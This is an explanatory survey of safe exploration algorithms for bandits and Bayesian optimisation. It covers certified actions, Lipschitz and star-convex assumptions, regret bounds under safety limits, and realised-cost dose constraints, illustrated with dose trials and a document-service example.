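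Under a limit on the policy's mean cost, the learner can start exploring at once. Even if the new version might destroy all of a visitor's work, the learner can assign it to as many as (0.01 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 0.9%, of visitors. That is about 900 of the 100,000 visitors, more than enough to tell the two cases apart. But if the version is faulty, the visitors whose results reveal the fault lose most of their documents.

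Liaw and Plaut describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two untested actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. A learner without a known safe action can only guess between them. A known safe action gives the learner a safe choice in the first round, but to try other actions safely, it also needs some reason to think that the results of one action are evidence about another.

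### Blending a new action with a safe one

Pacchiano and colleagues get this link from their linear model and the shape of the action set. They require the set to be star-convex around the safe action x₀, which means for every available action x it also contains every blend γx + (1 − γ)x₀, with γ between 0 and 1. Because costs are linear, the expected cost of a blend is γc(x) + (1 − γ)c₀.

Suppose a standard treatment has a toxicity of 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and a new treatment could have a toxicity of up to 1. A blend with 22% of the new treatment is safe even in the worst case, since 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.1 is just under 0.3. If doctors find that this blend has a toxicity of 0.16, they can work out, without giving anyone the full new treatment, that its toxicity would be about 0.37. That is above the limit, but blends with up to about 74% of the new treatment are safe.

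The same calculation magnifies measurement errors. If the doctors overestimate the toxicity of the 22% blend by 0.01, they overestimate the pure treatment's toxicity by about 0.045. They therefore have to increase the treatment's share in steps, as they collect more data.

Star-convexity is a weaker requirement than convexity, which requires the set to contain every blend of *any* two of its actions. The allowed doses of two drugs that patients must never take together can still form a star-convex set, as long as each drug is available at every dose down to zero. The document service's actions do not form a star-convex set, because 22% of version 12 does not exist.

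### Spreading out from a safe start

Many costs change gradually with a setting without being proportional to it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) used this property in SafeOpt, an algorithm they introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tested on film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt starts from one or more settings known to be safe, and it needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast the cost can change as the setting changes.

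Let u(x) be the highest plausible cost of a setting x that SafeOpt has already certified. Written for costs, its rule is to certify any other setting x′ for which

u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ,

where d is the distance between the two settings. If u(x) is correct, the true cost of x′ is at most c(x) + L·d(x, x′), which is within the limit. The same argument then covers the settings that SafeOpt certifies from x′, and so on.

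Suppose a nerve stimulator has settings from 0 to 10, the discomfort limit is 0.3, and discomfort changes by at most 0.1 per unit of setting. If the doctors know that setting 2 causes discomfort of at most 0.1, they can certify every setting up to 4. If tests at 4 give an upper bound of 0.15, they can go on to 5.5, and if tests at 5.5 give an upper bound of 0.25, they can go on to 6. The steps get shorter as the upper bound approaches the limit.

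SafeOpt calculates u(x) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at every setting from measurements at nearby ones and gives each prediction a margin of error. In each round, the algorithm identifies the certified settings that might be the best or might allow it to certify new ones, then tests the one with the widest margin of error.

A rover on Mars also has to drive to the locations it has certified. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) let the learner add a location only if it can get there from the certified area and get back. They simulated a rover on real Martian terrain and treated slopes above 29° as unsafe. Their rover never broke the limit, while an older method broke it once. They report that their rover certified 1,979 locations, compared with 674 for the older method. The grid had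 only 40 × 40 = 1,600 locations, so these can't be counts of distinct locations, and it is hard to say how much further their rover got.

### Safe actions out of reach

Sui and colleagues promise only that SafeOpt approaches the best setting "reachable under safety constraints". *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains how they define the reachable set. They start with the settings known to be safe, add all those that must also be safe given the Lipschitz constant, and repeat until there are none left to add.

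Suppose the stimulator exceeds the discomfort limit between settings 6 and 7, but is comfortable again from 7 to 10 and works much better there. Even with exact measurements of the discomfort at every setting up to 6, the learner could not reach those better settings, because the discomfort at 6 is already 0.3, which is too high to certify another step. Further tests don't help, because they would all be at 6 or below. The guarantee still holds, since it compares the learner's result only with the best setting the learner could have reached.

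Safe settings can also form a barrier if they are too close to the limit. If the stimulator has only whole-number settings, the learner can take a step only from a setting whose discomfort is at least 0.1 below the limit, so it can't get past a setting with a discomfort above 0.2. Imprecise measurements have a similar effect. Murali and colleagues estimate the safety of a location by averaging measurements within a radius λ. Safety can vary by Lλ within that radius, so their margin of error never falls below Lλ, however much data the rover collects.

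Barriers like this don't arise in the model of Pacchiano and colleagues, where costs are linear. If x₀ and x are both safe, every blend of the two is also safe, so there is always a safe path from x₀ to x. When the cost is only smooth, getting past a barrier requires a second starting point that is already known to be safe. For example, doctors who knew from other patients that setting 8 was comfortable could start there too.

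### Beliefs about the risk

Unrelated actions may also become permissible if the learner knows how likely each one is to be harmful. Suppose the engineers of the document service know that exactly one of their 100 new versions is faulty, but not which. A version chosen at random then has a 1% chance of being faulty. If δ is 0.01 for the whole run and also covers this uncertainty, the service can try one new version but not a second, because the chance that one of the two is faulty is 2%.

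*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* uses such beliefs for a weaker guarantee. The learner draws each action from a "portfolio", a set of probabilities like a mixture policy. The portfolio's expected reward under the learner's current beliefs must be at least equal to the safe action's. In one example, the safe action earns 0, and the rewards of four other actions are normally distributed with means 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner may choose the first of these four with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the expected reward is then 0.

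This guarantee holds only on average, since the third action has an 84% chance of being worse than the safe one. The expected gains from the promising actions offset the expected losses from the doubtful ones. The order of trials matters because, in this model, a single trial permanently reveals an action's reward. If the learner tries the first two actions on their own and both have negative rewards, it has no expected gain left to offset the risk of trying the third, and must use the safe action from then on.

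Beliefs about where a fault might lie are also useful when tests are harmless, such as when the service runs them on copies of documents. Suppose a fault affects one visit in 10,000, and only visitors with an old browser, who make up 1% of the total. Finding it by simulating ordinary visits would take 10,000 tests on average. An engineer who suspects old browsers and tests only those would need an average of 100.

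### When the assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees depend on the assumed model. Suppose the doctors assume that discomfort changes by at most 0.1 per unit, but above setting 5.5 it rises by 0.4 per unit. If the discomfort at 5.5 is 0.25, they will certify setting 6, where it is 0.45. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't protect against this, because δ accounts only for chance errors in the data. The measurements up to 5.5 fit a gentle or a steep rise above it equally well, just as data on the current version fit both a sound and a faulty new version.

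If the doctors assumed the cautious value L = 0.4 from the start, the first tests at setting 2 would let them certify only settings up to 2.5. On a device with whole-number settings, they would never get beyond 2.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a different assumption fails. SafeOpt's formula for its margin of error includes the norm of the unknown function, a number that is larger for functions that take extreme values or fluctuate a lot. S, the bound on the length of the parameter vectors, has the same role in LC-LUCB. As far as the researchers knew, everyone who had implemented SafeOpt or its variants had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as a margin of two standard deviations. The researchers ran the algorithm 10,000 times on one randomly generated function, with a valid Lipschitz constant.

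| Margin of error | Runs with at least one unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01, norm set to 2.5 instead of 10 | 1,338 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01, correct norm | 0 |

Setting δ = 0.01 should give no more than about 100 unsafe runs. But the failure rate depends heavily on the function. In a separate test with 100 functions, the rule-of-thumb margins missed part of the true function for 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

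An engineer who uses SafeOpt on a real machine doesn't know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from ordinary knowledge of the machine. If the engineer guesses too high, the margins become so wide that exploration stops.

They therefore propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which uses the statistical model only to decide which settings are worth testing. To decide what is safe, it relies on L and on an upper bound E on the noise in any single measurement. After measuring a cost C at setting x, it certifies x′ if

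C + E + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

The true cost of x is at most C + E, so the true cost of x′ is within the limit. If both bounds are right, this holds with certainty, without any δ. The drawback is that Fiedler and colleagues cannot prove that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in their experiments.

LoSBO still needs a value for L, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) remarks that finding an upper bound in practice "is not trivial", though engineers often know something about how sensitive a machine is to its settings. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from data is circular, because the learner must test the function to see how steep it is, and those tests already have to be safe.

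In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless estimate the norm during the run. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound larger than most of their norms. Their safety proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. This is more systematic than guessing, but the learner can't check the assumption in places it hasn't tested.

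### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

A learner that cannot certify an action may be able to do nothing instead. Liaw and Plaut include this option in their model. They assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever a situation is further than ln T from the familiar one, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes. In each cube it acts until it has data showing that acting there is harmful, and from then on it abstains there. Unlike LC-LUCB, it can act without first having evidence of safety, because a single mistake inside the region causes a loss of at most about L ln T, which Liaw and Plaut call bad but not catastrophic.

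If n numbers describe each situation, the algorithm's expected regret is at most of the order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term comes mainly from mistakes inside the region, and the second from rewards the learner misses by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. It does so very slowly, however. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T, because acting earns at most 1 a round. Even with n = 1 and all constants equal to 1, the first term alone exceeds T until there are about 24 million rounds.

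The guarantee requires that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the learner knows L and the noise level. Abstaining must also be harmless, which it isn't for a car in the middle of a motorway. Liaw and Plaut prove that no learner can make its average regret tend to zero if every situation is far from the familiar one, because acting might be good everywhere or terrible everywhere, and the learner can't find out which by abstaining.

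The learner could also hand unfamiliar decisions to a human expert, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose. Liaw and Plaut doubt there will be enough experts to supervise every system.

### Accepting a few harmful trials

Fiedler and colleagues note that some failures are tolerable. If a robot can crash without being damaged, a few crashes may be worth the faster learning. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), studies how few such failures a learner needs if it knows nothing about its actions in advance. After each trial, the learner sees only whether damage occurred.

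If safe actions never cause damage, the learner can drop any action the first time it causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability q then lasts 1/q trials on average. A version of the document service that fails in one visit out of 10 would reach about 10 visitors, and one that fails in one visit out of 1,000 would reach about 1,000, but in both cases only one visitor suffers the damage. The learner never drops a safe action, and the total number of damaging trials can't exceed the number of unsafe actions, however long the run.

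This rule is too strict for the document service, where even the current version occasionally loses a file. For such cases, Castellano and colleagues have the learner keep a running score for each action. Suppose a version is acceptable if it fails in at most 1% of visits, and the learner should drop no more than 5% of the versions that fail in at most 0.5%. The learner then adds 0.69 to a version's score after each failure, subtracts 0.005 after each success, and drops the version when its score reaches 3.

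A version that fails every time is removed after five visitors. One that fails slightly more than 1% of the time stays for 1,500 to 1,900 visitors on average, and 15 to 19 of them suffer a failure. Versions with failure rates between 0.5% and 1% may be kept or removed. If the service wants to remove no more than 1% of its good versions, it has to raise the threshold to 4.6. The version that always fails then harms seven people instead of five, and the one just over the limit stays for 2,400 to 2,700 visitors.

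## What the stricter limits cost in samples and reward

A stricter safety limit can reduce reward even when the learner can certify its actions. The learner may take longer to find the best permitted choice, which adds to its regret. That choice may also yield less reward than a looser limit would allow, and this loss continues after the learner has nothing left to learn. For experimenters who care more about data than immediate reward, the drawback is that a safety limit restricts which actions they can observe often.

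### Regret and the safety gap

The table gives the regret bounds that Pacchiano and colleagues prove or cite, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of entries in an action vector, K is the number of unrelated actions, and r₀ and c₀ are the expected reward and cost of the known safe action.

| Algorithm | What the limit applies to | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit without a safety limit | Nothing | d√T |
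| LC-LUCB | Each action | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T |
| OPLB | The policy's mean | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T |
| OPB (OPLB for unrelated actions) | The policy's mean | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) √(KT) |
| Safe-LTS | Each action | d^(3/2) √T/τ, if c₀ = 0 |
| Safe-LUCB | Each action | T^(2/3) |

Safe-LTS, by Moradipari and colleagues, uses Thompson sampling. In each round it draws random values for the unknown reward parameters, favouring values that fit the data, and acts as if they were true. It requires the safe action to be zero, such as giving no treatment.

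Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so Safe-LUCB has by far the weakest guarantee in a long run. But it solves a different problem, in which the learner never observes costs directly. Pacchiano and colleagues note that LC-LUCB would keep its better rate on that problem only in special cases.

In the bounds for LC-LUCB, OPLB and OPB, the reward lost to the safety constraint depends on the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). The numerator is the most that any action could improve on the safe one, since expected rewards are at most 1. The denominator is the safety gap. The bounds that Pacchiano and colleagues prove show that learning gets harder as this ratio grows, although they write the opposite at one point. If there are several limits, for example one for each side effect of a drug, the bounds use the smallest safety gap.

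The ratio comes from LC-LUCB's reward margin, which is wider than UCB's by a factor of 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). Suppose the safe action earns 0.5, the safety gap is 0.1, and the best permitted action earns 1 and costs exactly τ. Suppose the learner's estimates for the best action may also be wrong by 0.05. The learner may then overestimate that action's cost by 0.05, and it adds another 0.05 as a margin, so the action's highest plausible cost may be 0.1 above the limit.

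In that case the learner can certify only a blend of half the best action and half the safe one. This blend earns 0.75, which is 0.25 less than the best action, and its uncertainty is 0.025, half that of the best action. To rate the blend at least as highly as the best action, the learner must add ten times this uncertainty to the ordinary margin, which gives a factor of 11.

More data doesn't reduce the factor. If the possible error falls to 0.01, the learner can certify a blend with five sixths of the best action. This blend earns 0.083 less than the best action, but its uncertainty has also fallen, to 0.0083, so the learner still needs ten times as much. With a safety gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the factor is 101.

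LC-LUCB's regret bound is proportional to this factor. Average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so a learner with a factor of 11 may need 121 times as many rounds as an unconstrained one to guarantee the same average. With a factor of 101, it may need about 10,000 times as many.

These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be far too pessimistic. For the document service, with 101 versions, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the factor in OPB's bound is about 45. Over 100,000 visits, the bound on the loss is then about 2.5 million finished tasks, although the service would lose only 5,000 by never exploring. The bound falls below the loss from never exploring only after about 41 billion visits.

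Simulations show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Pacchiano and colleagues ran OPB on four actions, the best of which had a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2, while the safe action had a cost of 0. Both τ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2 permitted the best action, but regret was higher under the stricter limit. A learner that must allow for an untested action having a cost of 1 can at first choose that action in 80% of decisions under the looser limit, but in only 20% under the stricter one.

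### What no algorithm can avoid

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that respects the limit, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²),

provided the run is long enough. The first expression applies to linear bandits even without a safety limit, and the second is the price of a small safety gap.

The proof of the second expression uses a choice between arms like these. A safe arm earns 0.3, and its cost is below the limit by the safety gap g. Arm B earns 1, and its cost is above the limit by 2g. Arm C earns 0.6, but the learner doesn't know whether its cost equals B's or the safe arm's. If C's cost is high, the best policy uses B a third of the time and the safe arm otherwise, earning 0.53. If C's cost is low, the best policy uses C every time and earns 0.6.

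The learner can find out C's cost only by trying it. If C has the higher of its two possible costs, each trial replaces a use of B and loses 0.4. The two costs differ by 3g, and detecting that difference takes a number of trials proportional to 1/g². Making g one tenth as large therefore makes the total loss 100 times as large.

With r₀ = 0.5, the second expression is about 2.4 for a safety gap of 0.1 and 238 for a gap of 0.01. If each action has ten entries, 238 exceeds the first expression for about the first 2 million rounds. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the lower bound grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero. A company whose current service is that close to the limit would need a safer starting point, because a better algorithm could not solve the problem.

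The lower bound does not rule out improving on LC-LUCB in long runs. In LC-LUCB's guarantee, a small gap increases the factor that multiplies √T, while in the lower bound it adds a fixed amount that matters less as the run continues. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound depends correctly on the gap.

Because the proof works with mixtures of arms, the same expression applies to a limit on the policy's mean. A small safety gap therefore makes the bound large under both kinds of limit, and these bounds do not measure the difference in samples or reward between the two.

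### Reward that a stricter limit rules out

LC-LUCB and OPLB have regret bounds of the same order partly because the analysis compares each algorithm with its own best permitted choice. Those choices can differ a lot. Suppose a safe arm has an expected reward of 0.2 and no cost, a risky arm has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and τ is 0.1. Under a limit on the policy's mean, the best policy uses the risky arm in 10% of rounds and earns

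0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

Under a limit on each action, the learner may use only the safe arm, which earns 0.2 per round. That is 0.08 less than under the average limit, or 8,000 less over 100,000 rounds. In return, the stricter limit protects 10,000 people from an action whose cost is ten times the limit.

A learner with lower regret can still earn less reward. A learner that always uses the safe arm earns 20,000 over the 100,000 rounds and has no regret, because the safe arm is the best choice its limit allows. A learner under the looser limit might have a regret of 2,000 and still earn 26,000.

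In general, allowing a mixture of a safe arm and a risky arm with reward r₁ and cost c₁ adds

(τ − c₀)/(c₁ − c₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

to the reward per round. The first factor is the largest share of decisions that the risky arm can have. If the risky arm in the example cost 0.11 instead of 1, its share could be 91%, and the mixture would earn 0.93. The stricter limit would still allow only 0.2.

The stricter limit therefore loses the most reward when it rules out actions just above the limit, and the least when it rules out disastrous ones. For instance, ruling out the version of the document service that was popular but destroyed visitors' files loses only about 150 finished tasks per 100,000 visits. A service could set a limit well above τ on each version, to exclude disasters, and apply τ itself only to the average.

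As in the dose trial, the loss disappears if the learner can blend the actions instead of randomly choosing between them, and if each action's effect is proportional to its share of the blend. A blend with 10% of the risky arm then earns 0.28 and stays within both limits.

### Getting more data under the same limit

An experimenter may accept a lower reward during a test to learn which action to use afterwards. Over T rounds, a policy π tries action a about π(a)T times, so the margin of error for that action is proportional to 1/√(π(a)T). Zhu and Kveton therefore look for the policy whose least likely action has the highest probability, subject to the usual average safety constraint.

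Even under this loose limit, the common mixture of the baseline and uniform exploration wastes data. In the example with baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and α = 0.2, that mixture raises the smallest probability only to 0.205. Zhu and Kveton raise it to 0.26 with a method called water-filling:

1. Give each action the minimum it must keep, 1 − α times its baseline probability: 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. This leaves a probability of 0.20 to distribute.
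2. Raise the lowest action until it is level with the next. Going from 0.08 to 0.24 uses 0.16.
3. Raise these two together until nothing is left. The remaining 0.04 takes both to 0.26.

No safe policy can do better, because the third action has to keep a probability of 0.48. That leaves 0.52 for the other two, so they cannot both have more than 0.26. Water-filling needs 21% fewer rounds than the mixture to reach the same accuracy for the action that the mixture tries least often.

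If that action is disastrous, more people in each round receive it, but the number harmed for a given number of observations stays the same. Water-filling changes nothing for the document service, because all the new versions start with a probability of zero and so receive equal parts of the exploratory share, as they do under uniform exploration.

Earlier data can help more than a better allocation. Suppose the experimenter knows that all three expected rewards lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 is then safe, because even in the worst case the policy earns more than 80% of the baseline's reward. This raises the smallest action probability from 0.26 to 0.33. The guarantee may not hold if any expected reward is outside the assumed range.

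Zhu and Kveton also apply their method repeatedly in an algorithm called SafePE, which updates its policy using the results so far. SafePE's regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, even though the number of policy changes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This suits companies that cannot change their traffic allocation after every visit.

### Comparing two policies

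Water-filling measures all actions as evenly as the limit allows, which is inefficient if the experimenter only wants to know whether a new policy π₁ is better than the baseline π₀. Wan and colleagues designed SEPEC ("Safe Exploration for Policy Evaluation and Comparison") for this comparison. In their example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The difference in value is 0.3 × (r(a₂) − r(a₁)), so the experimenter learns nothing about this difference from trials of the third action.

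To estimate the difference, they multiply each observed reward by (π₁(a) − π₀(a))/π(a), where π is the policy that runs during the test. The variance of this estimate depends on unknown rewards and noise levels. Wan and colleagues replace these with upper bounds and minimise

Σ (π₁(a) − π₀(a))²/π(a)

over all policies that satisfy the safety limit. Without the limit, the best policy tries each action in proportion to the size of the difference between π₁(a) and π₀(a).

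The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is roughly proportional to this sum. The table applies the sum to the example, with a permitted loss of α = 0.2.

| Policy during the test | Probabilities of the three actions | Rounds, relative to the best design | Safe for all possible rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPEC without a safety limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Uniform exploration | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.5 | No |
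| SEPEC with the limit | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 1.7 | Yes |
| A/B test with an even split | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.0 | No |
| Safe mixture (80% π₀, 20% π₁) | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 2.3 | Yes |

The limit adds about 70% to the length of the test, and using the ordinary safe mixture instead of SEPEC adds another 37% to that. The even split takes longer than SEPEC and isn't safe. Water-filling gives the same policy as SEPEC here, but with α = 0.5 it tries all three actions equally often, while SEPEC tries the useless third action in only 25% of rounds.

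Wan and colleagues tested SEPEC in three kinds of simulation, each with 2,000 runs:

- Ten unrelated actions had expected rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. The learner had 100 earlier observations and 500 rounds.
- A similar problem had 30 kinds of user, some more common than others.
- In a linear problem, five numbers described each of 100 actions, and the learner had 100 earlier observations and 200 rounds.

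The new policy was better than the baseline in about half of the runs. The researchers measured the error in the estimated difference, how often a statistical test detected a real improvement, and how far the total expected reward fell below the safety floor.

SEPEC's shortfall was negligible throughout. It was more accurate than the safe mixture and water-filling, and detected more of the real improvements. The even A/B split and uniform exploration were slightly more accurate than SEPEC when the permitted loss was very small, but they had a considerable risk of falling below the floor. In the linear problem, the safety constraint reduced accuracy only slightly because each action also provided information about the others.

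The results were similar in experiments with images of handwritten digits. In one, the two policies were programs trained to recognise digits by different methods, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer. The learner had 1,000 rounds to find out which program was better.

These experiments support SEPEC as a way to get more information from a test with a limited average loss, but they are weaker evidence about safety. The researchers say that in the first simulation, the learner's initial belief about each action was centred on its true expected reward, an advantage real experimenters seldom have. The shortfall is also a total, so it could be zero even if a few people received a disastrous action.

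### Allowing a slowly growing number of violations

A learner that cannot certify untested actions can still try to stop using unsafe ones quickly. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* proposes algorithms for this that need no known safe action. The simplest one tries every action once and then repeats three steps:

1. It computes the lowest plausible cost of each action.
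2. It keeps every action whose lowest plausible cost is at most τ.
3. From these, it takes the action with the highest plausible reward.

Unlike LC-LUCB, this algorithm allows an action until the data show that it is unsafe. Each round adds to its regret either the lost reward or the amount by which the action's expected cost exceeds the limit, whichever is larger, so a high reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

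The number of times the learner takes an unsafe action grows only with log T, and the learner rules out the worst actions fastest. In the document service, the main term of the bound for the faulty version is about 3 visits out of 100,000, compared with about 50 in a 5% A/B test, though the full bound also includes smaller terms. Over 10 million visits, the main term would be about 4, compared with 5,000 in the A/B test. A version with an expected cost of 0.02, twice the limit, is much harder to detect. If it is otherwise the most attractive version, about 2,900 of the 100,000 visitors may get it.

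The paper also proves that some violations are unavoidable when the actions are unrelated. A learner that does well on every problem of this kind must try each unsafe action a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T.

A simulation with 50,000 rounds and 100 runs compared this approach with two algorithms that limit a policy's average cost, including an earlier one by Pacchiano and colleagues. The cost limit was 0.5. One arm earned 0.6 and cost exactly 0.5, and another earned the same but cost 0.6, so using the unsafe arm had no advantage even under a limit on average cost. The new algorithm used it about 550 times, while the other two used it at least 8,000 times. Those two choose among all possible mixtures, which the researchers explain requires much more exploration.

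When the arm with a cost of 0.5 had a reward of only 0.5, always choosing it was exactly as good as alternating between the unsafe arm and a safer one with a reward and cost of 0.4. An average-based algorithm settled on one of these two policies essentially at random, so its expected number of unsafe choices grew in proportion to the length of the run.

The researchers also simulated a dose trial with data from a real study of a rheumatoid arthritis drug.

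| Dose | Patients who responded | Patients with infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With a limit of 21% on infections, the best permitted dose is 75 mg, and the doses of 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. The main term of the theoretical bound allows about 880 unsafe doses among 50,000 patients, and the number in simulations stayed well within the bound. If the limit were 20%, the 150 mg dose would also be unsafe, but by less than one percentage point. The researchers expected the learner to need about 100,000 patients before it gave this dose to fewer than a third of them.

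They consider a slightly raised risk acceptable for a few patients if it helps to find a good dose for everyone. That view is easier to defend when the possible harm is nausea than when it is permanent injury. Since the learner tries every action once, at least one patient is certain to receive the most dangerous dose.

### Searching for a safe action without safety during the search

The safety limit can also apply only to the action the learner finally recommends. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm called BESIDE ("Best Safe Arm Identification") that may test any available action before making its recommendation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended action earns at most ε less than the best safe action and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

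BESIDE works in rounds, halving its tolerance for error each time. In each round, it first chooses tests that improve its estimates of how safe each action is, then tests that measure how far each action's reward falls below that of the best action it knows to be safe. To rule out an action, it needs to prove only that the action is unsafe or that it is inferior, whichever takes fewer tests.

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three actions. The first is clearly safe and has the highest reward. The second has almost as high a reward but is very unsafe, so a few safety measurements are enough to exclude it. The third is only slightly unsafe but has a much lower reward, so the learner can exclude it on reward without determining whether it is safe. A learner that tried to measure every action's safety and reward precisely would spend most of its tests on differences that don't affect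 the choice.

In a drug trial, each of the few measurements needed to rule out the second action would expose a patient to a very unsafe treatment. Wang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving only certified doses. BESIDE is better suited to tests that cannot hurt anyone, such as trying new versions of the document service on copies of files.

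## Safe averages with unsafe outcomes: noise and long sequences of actions

Certifying an action by its expected cost doesn't protect everyone who receives it. In the dose trial, the limit τ is 0.3, and LC-LUCB can eventually certify doses just below 0.6, where the expected toxicity is just under 0.3. If patients' reactions are equally likely to be stronger or weaker than average, nearly half of those who get this dose exceed the limit, even though every estimate is right. The share grows as the estimates become more certain and LC-LUCB certifies higher doses. Measured toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 7% of patients exceed the limit at the starting dose of 0.3, and about 50% do near 0.6.

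### Noise that grows with the dose

Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the toxicity that each patient actually experiences. In their model, giving a patient a dose x has the cost

C = g(x)(m + ξ),

where m is that patient's expected toxicity at the full dose and ξ is random noise. The function g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose, and the learner knows it in advance, for example from earlier studies. Because g also multiplies the noise, reactions become less predictable as the dose rises.

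To limit extreme reactions, the learner has to know how quickly they become rare. The model assumes that, for a known κ,

P(ξ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2κ²)).

If the noise follows a bell curve, κ is its standard deviation. The cost exceeds τ only if ξ is larger than τ/g(x) − m. The right-hand side of the inequality equals δ when ε = κ√(2 ln(1/δ)), so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most δ as long as τ/g(x) − m is at least that large. Rearranging gives the condition

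g(x)(m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose again that m = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, that g(x) = x, and that the noise follows a bell curve with κ = 0.2.

| Limit | Largest permitted dose | Patients above 0.3 at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected toxicity only | 0.60 | 50% |
| Realised toxicity, δ = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Realised toxicity, δ = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.1% |

Limiting the realised toxicity instead of the expected toxicity halves the dose, and also halves the benefit if the benefit is proportional to the dose. Making δ five times smaller lowers the dose by only another tenth. Fewer patients exceed the limit than δ allows, because the condition has to cover every noise distribution that satisfies the assumption. Doctors who knew the noise followed a bell curve could give a dose of 0.36 with δ = 0.05.

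The protection depends on κ. If toxicity scores always lie within a known range, half the width of that range is a safe value, but it can be very cautious. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 patients have a score of 1, five have a score of 21, and the limit is 3. The range is 20 wide, so κ is 10, and with δ = 0.05 the condition permits only 11% of the dose. If scores shrink in proportion to the dose, even the five worst-affected patients would then score about 2.4. A doctor who instead estimated κ from a dozen patients with mild reactions would set it far too low.

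### Better estimates do not remove the noise

The algorithm doesn't need to be given a safe starting dose, because a dose of zero does no harm. If the doctors know that m is at most 1, the condition allows a first dose of 0.20 with δ = 0.05.

The learner then divides each observed cost by g(x), which leaves m + ξ, and builds a confidence set from these values as LC-LUCB does. It uses the patient's characteristics, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to predict m for each new patient. It then finds the largest dose that satisfies the condition at the highest plausible m. It gives that dose if the highest plausible benefit is positive and gives nothing otherwise.

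Suppose all patients have the same m and the first 25 give an estimate of 0.5. With a margin of two standard deviations, the highest plausible m is 0.58 and the permitted dose rises from 0.20 to 0.28. With unlimited data it rises to 0.30 and no further, because unlimited data removes the estimation error but not the noise. The estimation error has its own failure probability, δ′, separate from the δ that covers the noise.

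Dividing by g(x) makes the noise equally large at every dose, so a patient who gets 1% of the dose provides as much information about m as one who gets all of it. In the earlier dose trial, where the noise didn't depend on the dose, larger doses were more informative. The equal noise may not carry over to real trials, because a laboratory test has some measurement error whatever the dose, and dividing by a small g(x) would magnify that error. The model therefore makes cautious exploration look easier than it is likely to be.

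The regret bound grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on δ. As with the other algorithms, regret doesn't count the benefit lost because of the limit itself, here by halving everyone's dose.

### What the simulation compares

Dragazis and Pacchiano tested the algorithm on randomly generated patients, each described by 5 or 10 numbers. They ran each configuration for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds and compared the algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost, as Pacchiano and colleagues do.

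| Cost limit τ | Rounds above the limit, realised-cost algorithm | Rounds above the limit, expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

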